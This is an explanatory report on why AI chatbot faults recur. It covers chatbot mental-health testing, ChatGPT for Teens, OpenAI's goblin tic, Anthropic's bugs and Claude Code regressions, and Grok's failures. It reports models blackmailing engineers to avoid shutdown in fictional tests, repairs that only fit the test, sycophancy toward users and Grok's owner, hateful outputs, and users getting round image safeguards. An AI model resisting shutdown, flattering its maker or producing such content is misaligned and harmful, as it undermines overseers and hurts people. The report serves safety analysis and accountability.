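In October 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The MIT lab that had earlier studied ChatGPT users with OpenAI also found a significant improvement, though GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

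The following month, the same two groups tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions that affect teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that all four often answered clear, single messages well but did much worse in longer conversations. When testers revealed symptoms gradually, the chatbots missed warning signs, followed distracting details, or offered medical explanations for psychiatric emergencies. This suggests that the weakness is common to current chatbots rather than specific to OpenAI's training. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests took place before it introduced important safety updates.

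OpenAI had just reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI's test involved requests for instructions for self-harm or suicide, which are much easier to recognise than a user gradually becoming manic.

### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of protections and study features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it classifies as belonging to people aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's new research arm, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s in its October report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

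Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. In *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (NPR, 2026), the institute's director, Tom Siegel, said the chatbot's answers in crises were generally shorter and better. But it still talked to teenagers like a friend, and it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that child psychiatrists judged necessary. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even when testers wrote that they were 13.

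The parental alerts were the most disputed. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parents, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, which is a serious objection to tests this short. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for longer.

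OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to the accounts that the institute tested for weeks. Before the launch, one such account produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account also produced two, both within an hour of testing on the topic. The later alerts came faster, but two alerts are very little evidence.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on a long history of troubling conversations and not on the severity of what a teenager writes. Its tests can't establish this, because the accounts that produced alerts were old and paid, while those that produced none were new and free. Even so, parents couldn't safely assume that no alert meant no problem, especially since OpenAI hadn't made the three-hour delay clear until after the testing. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*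 (2026) notes that the institute's parent organisation receives money from OpenAI. This makes a bias against the company less likely.

### The states sue

A week after that verdict, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their central allegation, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Iowa's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others.

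*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The allegation that OpenAI deliberately designed its chatbot to exploit vulnerable people goes further than the public evidence. The evidence shows that the company accepted a risk by training on user approval and tracking return visits despite warnings from its own staff. The allegation that it misled the public may be easier to test, because a court can compare what the company told customers with what its staff knew.

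The states want money and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. An order on ChatGPT could require safeguards that OpenAI is now free to weaken or remove.

In its defence, OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Even if both figures are accurate, they provide little information about the teenagers most at risk, because a small number who talk to it for hours would barely change the average.

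## Does finding the technical cause stop the fault from returning?

OpenAI explained in detail why GPT-5.5 kept bringing up goblins, though it never explained why the model did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about mental health. The goblin habit was trivial, but it is one of the few that a company has traced to the particular reward that caused it, and the next model still had it.

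### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

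OpenAI didn't think the rise looked especially alarming at the time, which was understandable, because a rare word that becomes 175% more common is still rare. If one answer in 100,000 had mentioned goblins before, fewer than three in 100,000 would have mentioned them after. (OpenAI didn't publish the actual rate.) But the rise also meant that something in training had unintentionally changed the model's vocabulary, and OpenAI seems not to have pursued the reason for several months.

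With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. OpenAI investigated again and found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.

Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Their rate of goblin mentions per response was therefore about 78 times that of all other responses ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)).

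That ratio doesn't prove that training was at fault, because the model was prompted to be whimsical and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. To hold the question constant, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by mentions of creatures would have done so in about half.

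OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, but goblins also appeared in answers to users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A model uses the same weights whichever personality is switched on, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely in one personality can make them more likely in all.

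OpenAI thinks a feedback loop could then have spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often in its practice answers.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model, having now studied the tic as an example of good writing, uses it even more.

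The fourth step matters most for later models because it puts the tic into the training data, where it can remain even after OpenAI switches off the reward that encouraged it.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 because the retired personality had produced two thirds of them. But the personality was a system prompt, and removing it didn't retrain the model, so GPT-5.4 presumably remained as likely to mention goblins in its other answers.

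GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When OpenAI searched the model's fine-tuning examples, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired that personality.

The symptom recurred from the same cause, but this doesn't show that the repair failed, because GPT-5.5 was already in training when the repair was made. A lab can truthfully announce that it has removed the cause of a fault and then, a month later, release a model that still has the fault. This is likely whenever a diagnosis takes months, because the next model's training overlaps with the current model's release. If OpenAI had split the November figures by personality, it might have found the cause in time to keep the fault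 out of GPT-5.5, though the pattern was fainter then.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI released the model with an extra instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly called for it (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Users found the instruction and made fun of it. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, OpenAI joined in, and Altman posted a joke prompt asking for GPT-6 to have "extra goblins". The company published its explanation only after the press took an interest.

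### Was the repair superficial?

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but some people thought it had treated only the symptom. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*, Andy Berman, the chief executive of the software company Runlayer, wrote on X that the behaviour had leaked across every personality and that OpenAI's fix was a system prompt telling the model not to talk about goblins. That is a fair description of what OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but not of the whole repair.

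A better criticism is that even those deeper repairs concern only goblins. OpenAI deleted one reward and a list of words. A reward meant for one fortieth of ChatGPT's answers can still alter all the others, and models still learn partly from earlier models' writing. The next reward for style could spread some other habit, much as the reward for user approval helped spread flattery in GPT-4o.

Goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because OpenAI could count a word, compare answers with and without it, and remove examples that contained it. No single word marks flattery or overconfidence. If the Nerdy reward had instead made the model slightly too sure of itself, users might never have noticed, and a text search wouldn't have found the examples to remove.

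OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing how its models behave and fixing the causes of problems. These tools could help more than the filter if the company uses them on every model and as soon as a figure looks odd. But when OpenAI published its account on 29 April, it had not yet released a model trained from the start without the faulty reward, so it had no result showing that the repair worked.

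### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic had already learned that a patch can hide the cause of a fault. In August 2025, users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. The models hadn't changed, but according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three bugs in its infrastructure (the software and chips that run a finished model for users) had made the answers worse.

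The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so some English answers had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious errors.

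The third bug is the most relevant to whether finding a cause is enough. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and other software then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes went missing, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched arithmetic. The model calculated with 16-bit numbers, but the chips' compiler converted some steps to 32-bit, so two parts of the program could rank different words as the most likely. In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code and, believing they had fixed the root cause, removed the workaround.

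The mismatch was a real cause, but so was the faster, approximate method the software used to find the most likely words. Under some conditions, this method returned completely wrong results, which the workaround had accidentally hidden. This second fault was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency because, it wrote, "Model quality is non-negotiable".

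OpenAI's goblin instruction in Codex is the same kind of patch. It suppresses the symptom, and it depends on later editors of the prompt remembering why the line is there.

### How long Anthropic took to notice

The routing bug ran for 30 days before Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. Complaints had surged on 29 August, but nobody connected them with that day's change in traffic. On 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, described the bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem eight days later disclosed that the share had peaked at 16%, and that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

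A small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users, because heavy users send so many. At the early rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going to a wrong server, if each were independent (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). In fact, once the system had sent someone to a wrong server, it tended to send their next messages there too. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague using the same product noticed nothing, which helps to explain why the complaints seemed contradictory.

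Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its standard tests hadn't shown the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different machines. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that another set of bugs earlier that summer had affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours.

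The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints. It had already added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its output for someone to look at. Hearn's point is a good one, because a unit test can show which part broke before release, while broad evaluations show that something is wrong with the whole.

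### Claude Code, seven months later

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code's users complained again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the problems varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they used. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions, an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and several people said Anthropic's response had left them feeling "gaslit".

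The product again had three overlapping faults: the shallower default reasoning, the deleted reasoning and the word limit. The table compares them with the 2025 bugs.

| Fault | In effect | What Anthropic disclosed about its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | Models and dates, no share |
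| Likeliest word dropped | Late August – 12 September 2025 | Models and dates, no share |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Most users kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 – 20 April 2026 | One evaluation fell by 3% |

Anthropic didn't say what share of users or requests any of the 2026 faults affected, so readers can't compare the size of the two episodes. The second postmortem was less informative than the first here.

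Less than six months after declaring quality non-negotiable, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. A message in the product explained the change. Anthropic's tests before release had shown that it made Claude slightly less intelligent but greatly shortened waits, and the company judged the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and 34 days later Anthropic reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff".

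The deleted reasoning was the result of a true bug. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but it then kept clearing the reasoning at every turn. Claude went on editing files without a record of why it had made its previous edits. The bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster, which users had reported as a separate problem.

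Several human and automated code reviews missed the fault, as did unit tests, tests of the whole program and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it inside the company. After the investigation began, engineers still needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The word limit also applied to Claude's final answers, usually capping them at 100 words. Anthropic tested the limit for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

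A drop that small is easy to miss. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each task. On a test of 200 tasks, chance alone would typically make two runs differ by four or five percentage points, so comparing them would not reliably reveal a real drop of three points. Anthropic would need about 1,900 tasks in each run for a three-point drop to be twice the typical random difference. The drop still matters, because people who use the tool all day give it far more than 200 tasks.

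### Was it the same gap?

None of the technical causes of the 2025 problems returned in 2026, but both times users noticed something was wrong before Anthropic understood it. The company began investigating in early March 2026 and at first couldn't distinguish users' reports from ordinary variation in feedback. The problems didn't appear in its evaluations or its staff's own use. In September 2025, Anthropic had given almost the same account of the earlier problems.

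Anthropic made some progress. It says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the programming interface and the systems that run the models were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had taken weeks to find the faults in those systems. The continuous checks it had promised may explain the difference. If so, the 2025 failure led to a lasting improvement in the part of the system where it had occurred.

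The lesson from the earlier failure didn't carry over to Claude Code, the product built on top of the model. Many employees were using a version made for trying out new features, so they weren't testing what customers had. Within days of the release, Anthropic was able to run the evaluation that caught the word limit, but it hadn't done so beforehand. This is close to a decision recurrence, because the company again relied on checks that didn't match what its users were getting, about six months after explaining why such checks had failed.

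Anthropic's promises of April 2026 address this more directly. The company said more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable would also get a trial period and a gradual release. These rules would be standing practice if the company follows them. But it didn't commit to a score at which it would block a change, so the judgement that failed in March could fail again.

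### Repairs that only fit the test

If a bad line of code or a reward causes a fault, the lab can remove it. But many behavioural faults have no single part to remove, so the lab has to train the model out of them. The best evidence on how widely such training works comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in invented emergencies.

In 2025 the company had shown that models from several developers, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the main cause of this behavior in Claude was a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the model probably treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Claude misbehaved more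 when the AI in the story had a different name.

To fix the fault, the team first generated scenarios similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 in which the model had resisted temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This worked surprisingly badly, but examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The team then tried chats less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. The table gives amounts in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

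| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasons explained | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two repairs look equally good on this test, though one needed 28 times as much data. But the researchers also ran automated audits in quite different situations, and there training on advice had reduced misbehaviour while training on scenarios like the test had not. A lab that checked its repair only with the original test would have missed this difference, and a low score would no longer be much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

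This had already happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it and Haiku 4.5 partly on scenarios like the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training. An outsider who read only the blackmail score would have concluded that Anthropic had solved the problem one model earlier than it did.

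Kutasov and colleagues think narrow training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. By that standard, OpenAI's filter was a reasonable response to the goblins if they were the whole problem. But a lab has to know how broad a fault is before it can choose the repair, and the symptom reported in the news doesn't show this.

Broader repairs don't always work either. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. They found that the benefits of such training survived later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one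 trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the method depends heavily on the details.

A repair's effect can also depend on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. A lab that reuses a repair on a newer model therefore can't assume it will have the same effect.

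More optimistic evidence came in August, from Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The company had Claude search for training methods that would correct ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception, one at a time. Claude found a fix for each that improved scores on the chosen benchmarks without making the models less capable. If labs can automate repairs in this way, they can fix far more faults. But the first repair for blackmail had also improved scores on the benchmark it targeted, so each fix still needs to be checked on tests that weren't used to find it.

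Anthropic's own specialists remained cautious at the end of the year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved much of its effort to finding the root causes of misbehaviour. That work is becoming harder in one respect, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves investigators less to read when they look into why it did something.

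## Why did Grok fail again after each explanation?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, usually gave an explanation within days when its chatbot Grok failed, while Anthropic took weeks to trace some of Claude's faults. Grok still had at least seven public failures between February 2025 and July 2026. In three of them, text had got into its system prompt without proper approval.

People can use Grok privately, in an app or on a website. They can also tag the @grok account on X, Musk's social network, and it replies in public. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* notes that these replies can go viral.

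| Failure | Stated cause | Change made or promised | Next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: prompt tells Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump | An employee edited the prompt without asking | Edit reversed | "White genocide" replies, three months later |
| 14 May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies | An unauthorised edit that bypassed review | Published prompts, stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring | Antisemitic posts, 54 days later |
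| 7–8 July 2025: antisemitic posts | Old code that added discarded instructions | Code removed, system reworked, new prompt published | Searches for Musk's views, within days |
| July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions | Model tried to agree with its maker | New prompt lines, "a fix to the underlying model" | Flattery of Musk, some months later |
| Late 2025: absurd praise of Musk | Manipulation by users | None in Musk's statement | Sexualised images, around the turn of the year |
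| December 2025 – January 2026: sexualised images of real people | Misuse by users | Limits on who can edit images and what they can make | Ways round the limits, still reported in June |
| July 2026: coding tool uploads users' folders | None by 15 July | Uploads switched off, deletion promised, code published | – |

### Two unapproved edits

In February 2025, just after xAI released Grok 3, users got it to say that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. 80,000 Hours' video investigation *MechaHitler* says xAI responded by adding an instruction to the system prompt, but users soon got around it. Such edits are tempting because, as the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial explained in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, it's hard to change what a model has learned, but a new prompt can force a view on it.

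Within days, users found another line in the prompt, telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that a former OpenAI employee, who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", had added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk wasn't involved, that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should".

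xAI's explanation was partly true. Users could see the line in Grok's prompt because xAI didn't hide its prompts. But one employee could evidently change the live product without a second person's approval, and reversing the edit didn't fix that.

On 14 May, @grok started answering questions about baseball and business software with comments on a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. It said someone had circumvented its review process and told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't disclose who had made the change or its exact wording.

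Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, so some people suspected him of editing Grok's prompt. A journalist asked Grok, which replied that he probably hadn't, because he wouldn't need to do it secretly. That reply isn't evidence either way, because a chatbot has no record of who edited its prompt.

This time xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These promises were much better than February's response because they covered future changes as well as the one that had gone wrong.

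### Sixteen hours in July

In June, after Grok answered that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the 4 July weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok in its published prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that on 5 July Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios.

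Two days later, at about 11 p.m. in California, xAI updated code that @grok relied on. The update accidentally added instructions that the company had discarded. Grok then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a political commentator. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 the next afternoon.

The company first announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. A few days later it apologised and gave a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI had run experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find which ones were responsible. It blamed three lines:

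1. Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
2. It should understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its response.
3. It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat information from the post.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but Grok, like Bing's chatbot, tends to continue in the manner of the text it is given, which includes both the instructions and the thread. Suppose someone posts a nasty joke about a stranger with a Jewish surname and asks Grok to comment. An ordinary assistant would probably summarize the post neutrally or decline. The second line makes a nasty reply more likely, and the third discourages the neutral summary. The first may make the reply bigoted, because people who announce online that they don't mind offending the politically correct often go on to say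 something bigoted.

Grok was instructed to match the tone of the conversation, which included its own earlier replies, so one hateful reply made another more likely. xAI acknowledged that the instructions had reinforced "any previously user-triggered leanings, including any hate speech" in the same thread.

The damage the instructions do also depends on the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a hateful thread with a hateful reply one time in 10,000, and that each of the three lines multiplies the odds by ten. Together they multiply the odds by 1,000, so about one reply in eleven is hateful. If another model started at one in ten million, the same lines would raise its rate only to about one in 10,000.

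### How the May promises held up

xAI did publish its prompts, so outsiders could read the changes it made that weekend. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, discussed them with Fortune (2025). Two months earlier the prompt had warned Grok only not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. But the "politically correct" line that xAI later blamed was missing from the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. xAI updated the public collection by hand, so it showed what the company had chosen to publish and not necessarily what Grok received. Willison recommended publishing every new prompt automatically.

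xAI had promised to review employees' changes to the prompt. In July, the text that caused the failure got in through a change to other code, and xAI didn't say in its explanation whether anyone had reviewed that change. Either the reviewers missed the problem or the new checks didn't apply to that change.

The monitoring team did worst. 80,000 Hours found that Polish users were getting abusive replies on Tuesday morning, while it was still night in California. xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. The exchange that first made the antisemitic replies notorious began at about 8 a.m., and xAI switched off Grok's replies seven hours later. The old instructions were live for 16 hours, about as long as Microsoft left Tay online in 2016.

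The three prompt failures had different immediate causes. In February an employee changed the prompt without asking, in May someone bypassed the review, and in July the text arrived by accident. One check could have stopped all three. Just before Grok receives its instructions, a program could compare them with a version that a second person has approved, and block them if they differ. Reviewing employees' edits is weaker, because text can reach the model in other ways.

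Publishing the prompts still helped outsiders check how Grok had changed. The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, this let reporters recreate the chatbot's earlier behaviour and follow its shift to the right. Outsiders can rarely test a company's past decisions so directly, although this method misses the effect of any unpublished instructions.

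### Was it the prompt or the model?

xAI called the July posts an isolated incident and blamed the prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Musk also blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports. But after Grok was back, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both MechaHitler and an excessively "woke" chatbot. He had spent several hours trying to do it with the system prompt and had given up. Musk thought the trouble lay in the foundation model, the general model underneath the chatbot, which in his view had learned too much garbage from its training data.

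There is good evidence that the prompt mattered. xAI found the three lines by experiment, and Mowshowitz, in *No Grok No* (2025), cites reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public one was praising Hitler. If both versions used the same model, the difference must have come from the text and software around it. But they may have used different models. 80,000 Hours mentions evidence that xAI had quietly introduced a new reasoning model over the weekend and that this model wrote the posts.

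The model seems to have mattered too. Willison (2026) reports software developer Ian Bicking's objection that a tweak to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Mowshowitz was also confident that the published "politically incorrect" line wouldn't have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also retrained Grok. Both objections came before xAI disclosed the lines it blamed, which were more provocative. But those lines did not amount to an order to praise Hitler, and Grok's reply about Hollywood came before the faulty update.

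The old instructions probably triggered the worst posts, as xAI said, which would explain the timing. But Grok must also have been unusually easy to influence, like the first model in the invented example, and xAI probably should have included that in its explanation.

### Grok and its owner

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it silenced @grok. Users quickly noticed that the new model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When someone asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. It didn't do this when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that the wording of the question mattered. If users asked whom "one" should support, Grok consulted a range of sources.

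Grok's published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025) quotes the engineer Tim Kellogg, who said that earlier oddities had come from prompt changes but that this one seemed "baked into the core of Grok".

xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025), in *xAI*, reproduces, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Knowing who had made it, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said, so that it could agree. The company described a second fault as well. When users asked for Grok's surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The publicity about one failure had thus helped cause another within days.

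xAI fixed both faults by adding lines to the prompt. One of them says that responses "must stem from your independent analysis". In a note in the published file, the company added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". It had apparently accepted that this problem, at least, went deeper than the prompt. Private Eye reports that 36 hours after xAI's changes to stop the antisemitism, Grok 4 was still giving its surname as Hitler and offering opinions on which were the "good races".

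Late in 2025, Grok began praising Musk in absurd terms, including for his supposed talent at drinking urine. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it, according to PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best*. The magazine thought it more likely that Musk had made Grok flatter him, but this was a guess. Landymore's *Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person on the Planet* describes another exchange, in which Grok chose to save Musk's brain over the lives of all Jewish people.

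Users were probably asking leading questions, as Musk claimed. But Grok 4 had already shown in July that it tended to side with its owner without instructions to do so, so the flattery looks like a more absurd example of the same problem. If xAI finished the fix it had promised for the model, that fix wasn't enough.

### Images of real people

In December 2025, xAI let all users generate and edit images with Grok. Many posted photos of real women or children and told Grok to undress them. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an analysis that found about 6,700 such images an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

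xAI published no explanation for days. An apology circulated, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) notes that Grok had written it at a user's request. When the company responded, it first insisted that "legacy media lies". X's safety team then warned that it would treat people who used Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it.

Punishing those users is reasonable, but xAI had supplied the tool. heise online's *Media report*, a summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, says that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. OpenAI's managers had released a flattering update despite testers' doubts, but those doubts were vaguer than the warnings at X, which described the harm that followed.

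After the outcry, xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. It then said it would block sexualised images of real people in countries where such images were illegal, and tried to hire more safety experts, according to The Independent. But on the evening X announced further safeguards, reporters from The Verge could still use a free account to make revealing images of people in the Grok app.

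Five months later, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform was still hosting explicit AI-generated images. The company says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

### What regulators did

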